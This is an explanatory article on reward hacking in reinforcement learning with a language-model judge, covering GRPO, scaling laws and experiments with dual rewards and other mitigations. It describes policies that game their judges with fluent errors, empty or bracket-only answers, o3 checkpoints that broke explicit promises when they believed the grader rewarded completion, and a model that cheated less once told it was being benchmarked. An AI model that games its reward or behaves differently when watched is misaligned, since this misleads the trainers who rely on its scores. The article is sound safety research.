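# Reward hacking when one language model grades another, and how well dual rewards resist it

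## How a model trained on another model's score learns to satisfy the grader

Reward hacking happens when a machine-learning system raises its training score in ways that don't advance the intended goal, or that set it back. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Many early examples came from games and robotics. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. When a language model is trained this way, the reward often comes from a second language model that reads and scores its answers, so the first model learns to write whatever the second scores highly. Many of those answers are also what the trainers wanted, but the first model is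 rewarded for the others too.

One countermeasure is a dual-reward scheme, which combines the grader's score with at least one other signal, such as a second grader, a rule-based check or a penalty, so that exploiting one signal is not enough to earn a high reward. How much protection this gives depends on how the training works.

### The training loop

Practitioners call the model in training the policy. In each training step, the policy writes several complete answers to a prompt, such as a request to summarise a news article. A grader, meaning any model whose output serves as a reward, gives each answer a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make higher-scoring answers more likely for similar prompts. A training run repeats this over many prompts, for hundreds or thousands of steps.

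Nobody shows the policy a good answer in this loop, which is the main difference from supervised fine-tuning, the usual earlier stage, where a model learns to reproduce examples. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, imitation limits a model to the level of its demonstrators, while reinforcement learning limits it to what the reward can identify as good. If the reward scores a good answer the same as one that merely resembles it, the policy has no other way to learn the difference.

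For some tasks, a program can score the answers by comparing the final number in a mathematics answer with the known solution, or by running code against tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts such verifiable rewards among the reasons reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models like OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. No comparable program exists for summaries or medical advice. People could score those, but a run that draws 1,000 answers per step for 500 steps produces 500,000 answers, and human labels are expensive, so developers use a model to score them instead.

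The grading model is either a reward model or a judge. A reward model is a network trained on human preference data to score an answer with a single number. Usually, people pick the better of two answers, and training adjusts the network's scores until the gap between them predicts the choice. Under the standard formula, a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scored answer, and a gap of 2 to 88%. A judge is a language model that developers prompt or fine-tune to score or compare answers, often against written criteria. Both produce a proxy reward, a number that stands in for what the trainers want.

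The number then has to become an update. A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes in its account of DeepSeek-R1. Older methods train a separate network to estimate how much reward to expect from a prompt. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group itself as the yardstick. For answer i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

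Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean reward of the group and s its standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose that in a group of eight answers, seven honest ones score 0.6 and one scores 1.0 because it contains a phrase that the grader overrates. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.13, so the overrated answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest answer gets −0.38. When all the other answers tie, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the overrating, and the overrated answer's advantage is always the square root of one less than the group size. An answer overrated by only 0.01 would get the same +2.65. In practice, honest answers rarely tie, and the effect of an overrating depends on its size relative to their spread.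 But when the grader gives honest answers nearly equal scores, a small scoring error can decide the direction of the update.

### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

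J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

π′ scores higher than π on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the owner values all three rooms equally, a proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no gain on it ever lowers the true value. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that counts every room can also be hackable, depending on the true values. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives 1 point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores a clean attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above a clean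 kitchen (3). It is therefore hard to tell which proxies are unhackable just by looking at the numbers.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies that can randomise freely, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost no proxy meets this condition, and a judge can fail it even when it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose a judge scores three answers 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and their true values are 1.0, 0.2 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer earns 0.9 from the judge but has a true value of 0.2. A policy that gives the best answer half the time and the worst answer the other half earns 0.5 on both measures. The judge therefore scores the first policy higher, although the second has the higher true value. The same problem can arise with language models because they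 also mix answers in this way.

For a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, provided the policies meet a mild geometric condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition in a correction to the original theorem. The guarantee doesn't help much in practice, since nobody knows in advance which policies a training run will pass through.

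The definition is deliberately cautious, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable if a bad pair exists anywhere, even if a training run never moves from one member of the pair to the other. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition from Laidlaw and others. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward on a reference policy's answers, and counts that proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what an experimenter can observe, which is whether a model trained on the proxy ends up worse than it started. Checking this requires a gold standard, a measure that the experimenter treats as the truth, such as a known correct answer or a stronger judge.

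### Why rare flaws spread

A flaw in the grader can do harm even if the policy rarely exploits it, because training samples so many answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand exploits the flaw. A step that draws 1,024 answers, eight for each of 128 prompts, has a 64% chance of containing at least one such answer, and ten steps almost certainly contain several. Each one gets a large advantage, as in the group of eight, and becomes a little more common.

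How common it becomes in the end depends on what holds the policy back. Trainers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and measure the drift by the KL divergence. To compute it, take an answer from the trained policy, find the logarithm of how much more probable that answer is now than under the starting model, and average over many answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The trainer then maximises

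average reward − β × KL divergence

where the weight β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the starting probability of each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. (The objective works out to a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy and this solution, so it is highest where that divergence is zero.)

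The exponential makes rare flaws dangerous. Suppose a flawed answer starts with a probability of 0.001 and scores 1.0, while honest answers all score 0.6. With β at 0.1, the odds of the flawed answer grow by a factor of exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, and its share rises from 0.1% to about 5%. If a trainer halves the penalty weight β to 0.05, perhaps because the policy was learning too slowly, the factor becomes exp(8), or about 3,000, and the flawed answer makes up about 75% of the output. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum. A short run stops well before it, which is one reason a flaw can seem harmless for a while and then take over.

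Averaging in a second grader can remove the flawed answer's advantage. If the second grader scores the flawed answer 0.2 and honest answers 0.6, both kinds average 0.6, and the flawed answer's share stays at 0.1%. If it shares the first grader's error and also gives the flawed answer 1.0, the average is still 1.0 and nothing changes. If it misses the flaw without rewarding it, and gives every answer 0.6, the gap between the flawed and honest answers halves, which has the same effect on the flawed answer as doubling β.

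| Second grader's score for the flawed answer | Average score | Final share, β = 0.1 | Final share, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no second grader | 1.0 | 5% | 75% |
| 1.0 (same error) | 1.0 | 5% | 75% |
| 0.6 (indifferent) | 0.8 | 0.7% | 5% |
| 0.2 (catches it) | 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

So the value of a second grader depends much more on how it scores the answers that the first one overrates than on its accuracy on ordinary answers. Two graders with similar training may well misjudge the same answers.

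More reassuringly, the formula only multiplies existing probabilities, so it cannot raise an answer's probability from zero. Consistent with this, *What Broke & Why* found that reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points, while the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The training mostly concentrated the output on things the model could already do. Likewise, a policy will learn the exploits that its starting model can already produce, and a more capable starting model can produce more of them.

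*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a mild case of reward hacking at OpenAI in 2026. The company had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" persona in its chatbot. The reward model also scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins or similar creatures, which nobody at OpenAI had asked for. Models trained on its scores learned to mention them. OpenAI then used those models' outputs to fine-tune further models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

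### How the true score rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI (2022), is the classic measurement of this process. It examines how the true quality of answers changes as a policy trains harder on a proxy. Using people as the source of truth would have required an enormous number of labels, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both its proxy score and its gold score, which was possible only because the gold standard was a model they could query at will.

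The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, levelled off and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. (This β has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty.) Roughly, α describes how much real improvement each unit of distance brings at the start, and β how quickly the exploitation of the proxy eats it up.

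For illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 = 1.5, so d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence about 20 nats. The gold score there is 1.8. It falls to about 1.3 by d = 8 and is back at zero near d = 12.2, where the run has gained nothing over the starting model. The proxy score looks excellent throughout. The peak also depends heavily on the proxy's quality. Lowering β to 0.3 moves it to about 106 nats. Even 20 nats gives the policy a lot of room to exploit the grader. By the definition of KL divergence, it takes only 13.8 nats to turn an answer with a starting probability of one in a million into the only answer the policy gives.

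Gao and colleagues varied the reward model's size, the amount of preference data and the policy's size one at a time. Larger proxy reward models did better, and in the reinforcement learning runs α could stay the same across sizes, so the improvement came through a smaller β. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This was surprising, since one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's flaws faster. I would not assume the result holds for today's models, which are far more capable than the GPT-3-era policies in the experiment.

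The widely used KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier, but at any given distance from the starting model, the policy was no better with the penalty than without it. In effect, the penalty worked like stopping the run early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Early stopping is hard to time in ordinary training because there is no gold score to check, and the proxy score does not show when the gold score has peaked.

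Independent, normally distributed noise in the grader cannot explain why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy equals the true score plus such noise, and the true score is also normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, and the true score never falls. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so either the noise did not fit these assumptions or something else was at work, such as answers that score well because they are bad in a way the proxy misses. Averaging in a second grader reliably helps against simple noise. If its noise is independent and of the same size, the real share of the gain rises from a half to two thirds. Averaging helps against a systematic flaw only if the second grader lacks that flaw.

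In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, went back to a question that the 2022 work had left open. Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. The new analysis supplies one. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

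√(min{log M, K}).

The reasoning treats training as selection among possible answers and assumes that their true quality follows a bell curve. A budget of K nats allows about as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so the gain in quality grows with the square root of K. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the others. The policy therefore cannot reliably do better than the best of those 2M, however large the budget.

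The distance budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats. Any distance beyond that adds risk without adding information. In the most favourable version of the bound, where every comparison bears on every prompt, a hundredfold increase from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by less than a quarter, from about 4.2 standard deviations to 5.2.

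Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97 to 99% of the variation. It is a limited guide to training against a judge, because it describes where the gain stops growing but does not predict the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. The tests also used two ways of reweighting or selecting a fixed model's answers, and GRPO, which keeps generating new answers from a changing policy, may behave differently. A judge that works from a prompt has no M to put into the formula, because no one trained it on a known number of comparisons for the task. The general lesson still applies that optimisation can improve quality only as far as the grader has information about it.

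### Learning about the grader itself

A policy can learn to exploit a grader without representing it, because training reinforces whichever outputs the grader overrates. A capable model can also learn a more general strategy, which is to work out what the grader probably rewards and then do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims at the grader's approval behaves identically to one that aims at the intended goal as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

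The researchers tested whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. At an earlier checkpoint, the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

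The result covers one lineage of models, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. It still raises a problem for the usual argument for dual rewards, which assumes that an exploit is a particular trick that a second grader can catch. A policy that has learned to model its graders could in principle model both.

Reward hacking rates vary widely among the models people use in late 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, shows agents cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same 25 scenarios. Low rates call for some caution because *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found, in a quick and tentative test, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated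 in 34% of runs in one environment, but in only 7% after a line in the prompt identified the environment as a benchmark. It is also unclear whether reward hacking increases or decreases with capability, and the studies that Rogero compares disagree.

### What a trainer can do with a second signal

A trainer can use a second reward signal in several ways besides averaging it with the first. One is to add it with some weight, as DeepSeek did for R1 when it added a reward for correct formatting, at a weight of 0.1, to the reward for a correct answer. With a plain sum, the policy may earn the easier reward and neglect the harder one. Gating avoids this by giving the second reward only when the policy has earned the first. The second signal can also be a penalty, which the trainer subtracts when a check or another model detects a known trick. Or the two rewards can stay separate, so that one is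 for the task and the other is for something else, such as an accurate report of how the policy did it. The trainer can also reward a second model for finding faults in the policy's answers. Finally, the trainer can leave the second signal out of the reward and use it only for measurement. Training then doesn't directly push the policy toward higher scores from this held-out judge, so a growing gap between those scores and the proxy reward is a warning that the policy has begun to exploit the grader.

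## One judge as the only reward: small models on school mathematics

A second reward signal is only worth adding if it does better than one judge alone, so it helps to know how badly one judge does. School mathematics suits this test because every problem has a known numerical answer. An experimenter can hide the answers from the judge, train a policy on the judge's scores, and use the answers as the gold standard. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) did this with GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems.

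### Training against a judge that lacks the answer

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (0.5B and 1.5B). After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems. Each run then used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps, sampling eight answers to each of eight problems per step. There was no KL penalty, and each run used one frozen judge. The judge was given the problem and the policy's solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the strength of its preference for "Yes" over "No", rescaled to between 0 and 1. Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, using eight judges from several model families.

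For each combination, Wang fixed an acceptance threshold before training, at the score that 80% of correct answers reached. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that reach it too. Some judges start with a high rate, so Wang tracked the fooled fraction,

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

where FPR₀ is the rate before training. It starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. With the 0.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge, for example, the false-positive rate rose from 0.27 to 0.86, which makes h about 0.81. Onset is the first step at which h reaches 0.5 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

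The judge's AUC, measured before training starts, is the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

These are the results for the 0.5B policy, which started with an accuracy of 0.33:

| Judge | Judge AUC | Share of test answers accepted, step 0 → 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | Onset (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
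| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 19 | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | 19 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 | 39 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | 25 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | 44 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 26 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | about 192 | 0.37 |

Under the 1.5B judge, acceptance rose from 0.68 to 1.00 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Under the 7B judge, the best one, acceptance rose only from 0.47 to 0.58, and accuracy stayed at 0.33 without improving. The onset for the 7B judge is an estimate, because only one of the four runs crossed the threshold before it ended.

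The accepted errors look like ordinary mistakes. At step 57 of a run with the 7B judge, the 1.5B policy was given a problem in which Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly found 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge scored the answer 0.82 and accepted it, although checking it takes one line of addition.

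Wang and an AI agent read 220 answers that the judges had accepted but the automatic check had marked wrong. The first error was a faulty solution plan in 127 of them and an arithmetic mistake in 54. The accepted wrong answers were usually slightly shorter than the rejected ones, so padding does not explain why the judges accepted them. Before training, the judges already accepted between 16% and 56% of the policies' wrong answers, so the policies did not have to invent a new way to fool the judges.

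### What the policies failed to learn

The true score never clearly rose in these runs, whereas in the experiments by Gao and colleagues it rose before it fell. No combination gained more than 0.04 in average accuracy at any point in training. A weak training recipe, rather than the judges, could explain that, so Wang repeated the training with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. On 500 test problems the 1.5B policy improved by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges' scores had limited this policy's gains. The 0.5B policy gained 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, and may have needed longer training whatever the reward. But its accuracy was 0.32 after 150 steps with the correct-answer reward, so the recipe alone does not explain the fall to 0.09.

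A developer relying on the training logs would have overestimated the policy's improvement. Under the 3B judge, the accuracy of the 1.5B policy's training answers rose from 0.51 to 0.74. But training samples answers at random, while Wang's tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. At step 50, accuracy had risen by 0.23 with random sampling but by only 0.035 with greedy decoding, a gain within the margin of error. The policy had mostly come to give the answers it already favoured more consistently, much like the concentration that *What Broke & Why* reported. This also happened under the correct-answer reward, so it is not a symptom of exploitation.

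Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had found a similar split in July with a different method. A 4B Qwen3 model wrote answers to GSM8K problems, judged them itself, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou made it answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the known answer, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed.

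A short formula limits how large that gap can get. If a is the policy's accuracy and FNR is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, then

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR ≤ 1 − a.

The judge can only overrate wrong answers, so a policy that gives few of them leaves little to exploit. In Zhou's main experiment, the gap reached 0.74 out of a possible 0.79. When the policies could reason step by step, they started with accuracies between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap ended between 0.09 and 0.13. Today's leading models would leave almost no room for a gap on GSM8K, but a large one could still open on tasks they often get wrong.

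### The judge's accuracy or its lead over the policy

Researchers disagree about what determines how quickly and how deeply a policy exploits its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", which suggests that the gap in ability between the two matters. Alternatively, the judge's own accuracy might matter, whichever policy it scores. If the gap is the deciding factor, an older model that works as a judge today will fail once the newer model it helps train overtakes it.

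The two accounts are hard to tell apart, because a more accurate judge also has a larger lead over any given policy. Wang looked for pairs of combinations where they disagree. The measure of the gap was

logit(judge AUC) − logit(policy accuracy)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). For the 0.5B policy with the 3B Qwen judge, an AUC of 0.844 and an accuracy of 0.33 give a gap of 2.40. For the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge, the figures are 0.873 and 0.61, and the gap is 1.49. If the gap governed exploitation, the 3B judge should have held out at least as long. Instead its onset came at step 26, against step 90 for the 7B judge, and its plateau was 0.82 against 0.41. A second pair pointed the same way. The 1.5B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 3B judge had over the 1.5B policy, but its onset came at step 19 rather than step 37. Wang had chosen both pairs before running any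 experiment with the 3B judge.

Across all 12 combinations, a higher AUC went with a lower plateau (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between gap and plateau was weaker (−0.30), and its interval includes zero.

That favours the judge's accuracy as the explanation, but 12 combinations are not enough to confirm it. For any one policy, the formula subtracts the same number from every judge's score, so the gap and the AUC rank the judges identically. Only differences between policies can distinguish the two explanations, and Wang had only two policies. When Wang compared the correlations directly, the intervals for the difference reached zero for both onset and plateau. The combinations also share judges and policies, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

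The experiment also does not really test a judge weaker than its policy. Only one judge was smaller, a 0.6B Qwen3 model paired with the 1.5B policy, and it solved 58.5% of the test problems against the policy's 61%. Its plateau was 0.98, but the 1.5B judge had already reached 0.97 with the same policy, so there was almost no room to do worse. Kenton and colleagues also found that weakening their judge further made hacking faster, which would be expected under either account. Wang's pairs do undermine the idea that a judge is safe if it is comfortably stronger than the policy.

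AUC is an imperfect guide too. The 8B Llama judge and the 3B Qwen judge had nearly the same AUC with the 0.5B policy, yet their plateaus were 0.67 and 0.82 respectively. One likely reason is that AUC measures how well the judge grades answers the policy writes before training, and training then shifts the policy towards answers the judge gets wrong.

### Giving the judge the reference answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that showing a judge the correct answer is not enough to stop it from accepting wrong ones. They trained a 7B policy against a 72B judge whose prompt included the reference answer. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers consisted of the same two-word phrase, one that would normally introduce a solution, with no solution after it. The judge accepted about 90% of the policy's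 answers.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves, find that their result matches the reference, and answer "yes" without properly reading what the policy wrote. They found some evidence for this by removing the question from the prompt, so that the 72B judge could only compare the answer with the reference. Its acceptance rate for empty answers fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K problems, but only from 62% to 50% on a set of general reasoning questions.

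They then tried ten empty responses, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock opening, on many judges and five datasets. The 72B judge accepted them 67% of the time on average, OpenAI's GPT-4o 15% and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 12%. Larger judges were not consistently better. Among Qwen2.5 judges, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters did better than those with 1.5 to 3 billion, which fits Wang's results, but the 32B and 72B judges did worse than the 7 to 14 billion group.

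To repair the flaw, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions written by a model, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and fine-tuned a 7B judge on both sets. The new judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. It still agreed closely with human graders. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. Without any fine-tuning, the same model accepted 12.6%, while an earlier judge trained only on the 160,000 accepted 1.1%, with a worst case of 11.5%. The extra examples mainly lowered the worst-case rate. A fixed list of ten responses is an easier test than a policy that can try thousands of variations.

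### Which flaw a policy finds first

Newer judges have fewer such flaws, but some still have them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two Qwen models released that year. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each empty or manipulative response on at most 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B also accepted almost none of these responses, except for a lone opening bracket, which it accepted on 85% of problems. This flaw can ruin a training run only if the policy at some point writes a lone bracket.

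Lyu and colleagues call the relevant quantity exposure:

exposure = answers per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.3% of answers earns about 0.7. The policy is therefore predicted to exploit the more common pattern first, although the other is the worse flaw in the judge.

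The researchers tested this with 14 known patterns and a 1.5B policy. The policy almost never produced any of the patterns on its own (19 times in about 175,000 answers), so the researchers mixed them into its fine-tuning data in different amounts. They recorded the exposures before training, then ran GRPO for 300 steps against seven judges that had the reference answers. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often came first in two.

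A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a fine-tuned version of it, which was more accurate on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933) but accepted several of the empty patterns much more often. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one of three. This complicates the case for judge accuracy in the dispute above, because only accuracy on the answers the policy is likely to produce protects a run.

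Exposure also predicted when a pattern would take off. The first exploited patterns took off after earning between 234 and 804 rewards, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time this took. No pattern with an exposure below 1.9 took off in these runs.

Problem difficulty also mattered. All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, because GRPO gives an exploit a much larger advantage when honest attempts usually fail. If a judge accepts a fraction q of the answers in a group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of about √((1 − q)/q). Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers on hard problems, which makes the advantage about 2, and nearly two thirds on easy problems, which makes it about 0.75.

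The most discouraging result for anyone who hopes to patch a judge one flaw at a time comes from four runs that the researchers repeated with a rule blocking one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and it switched to another with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

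The method needs a list of known patterns, and it predicts only the first to take off. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more readily later replaced the first one. Planted patterns may also behave differently from flaws that a policy finds by itself. Wang's policies found such flaws without any planting. In the run with the 0.5B policy and the 1.5B judge, each step drew 64 answers, about 78% of them wrong, and the judge accepted about 45% of the wrong ones, or some 22 per step from the start. That is far above the exposures at which Lyu and colleagues saw patterns take off. But fluent mistakes in arithmetic and planning do not form a single pattern that a rule could block.

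### Slowing exploitation without a second signal

Some of this is avoidable with a single judge. Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's. The judge's false-positive rate fell from 0.72 to 0.01, and exploitation did not develop when this version was the reward. This protection depends on the judge's ability to solve the problem. A judge that commits first and requires an exact match accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. The method also needs a short final answer to compare, which a summary or an essay does not have.

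Changing the training algorithm is the other option. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that true quality changes gradually between similar answers. If a judge's score jumps when an answer changes only slightly, some of the jump is probably error. A policy that has settled on such a narrow peak will lose a lot of reward when its weights change a little. Their method, gradient regularisation, therefore maximises

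J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training towards broad, flat peaks. Unlike a KL penalty, it does not tie the policy to its starting point. In practice the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, and computes it again on the same answers to see how fast it changes. This more than doubles the time for each update, but generating the answers takes far longer anyway.

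Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with a 1.5B judge that received the true answer and scored correctness from 1 to 5. The policy also earned small rewards for correct formatting. These are the test accuracies:

| Reward and regularisation | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
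| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule that checks the answer, no regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without regularisation, the policy learned to raise the judge's scores by adding unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, and the 1.5B policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. A KL penalty prevented that collapse, although KL penalties did not prevent hacking in a larger experiment with several judges, which a later section covers. Gradient regularisation worked better than the KL penalty but did not fully make up for the weak judge. For the 0.5B policy, it closed about two thirds of the gap between training with the unregularised judge and training with the rule. With gradient regularisation, the 1.5B judge also produced a policy about as accurate as one trained with a 4B judge without regularisation, in slightly less computing time.

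The comparison with the KL penalty may make the new method look better than it is. The researchers took the strengths of both penalties from other experiments without tuning them for mathematics, but the runs with gradient regularisation used a higher learning rate, which had worked better in a trial. The theory also assumes that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete.

More seriously, Ackermann and colleagues themselves warn that a judge may have broad regions of error as well as narrow ones. Gradient regularisation could then steer a policy towards the broad ones. The brackets and tags in their experiment look like a narrow flaw. Wang's judges accepted many different fluent mistakes, which looks more like a broad flaw, and a flat peak would offer little protection against it.

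## A second judge that measures the error: two experiments with rubric grading

Unlike a school mathematics problem, a request for medical advice has no known answer, so an experimenter who suspects that a policy is exploiting its judge needs another way to check the judge's scores. Two experiments from 2026 use extra judges for this, though neither tries to prevent reward hacking. One plants a known bias in the reward and tracks how much of the score comes from it. The other has a panel of stronger judges regrade whatever the training judge gave credit for.

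### Training on a rubric

Both experiments train on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presented the method as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can check. A strong language model writes a separate rubric for each prompt, with a reference answer to guide it. During training, a judge compares each of the policy's answers with the rubric, and GRPO turns the scores into updates as usual. The score is most often a weighted share of the criteria met:

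R = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

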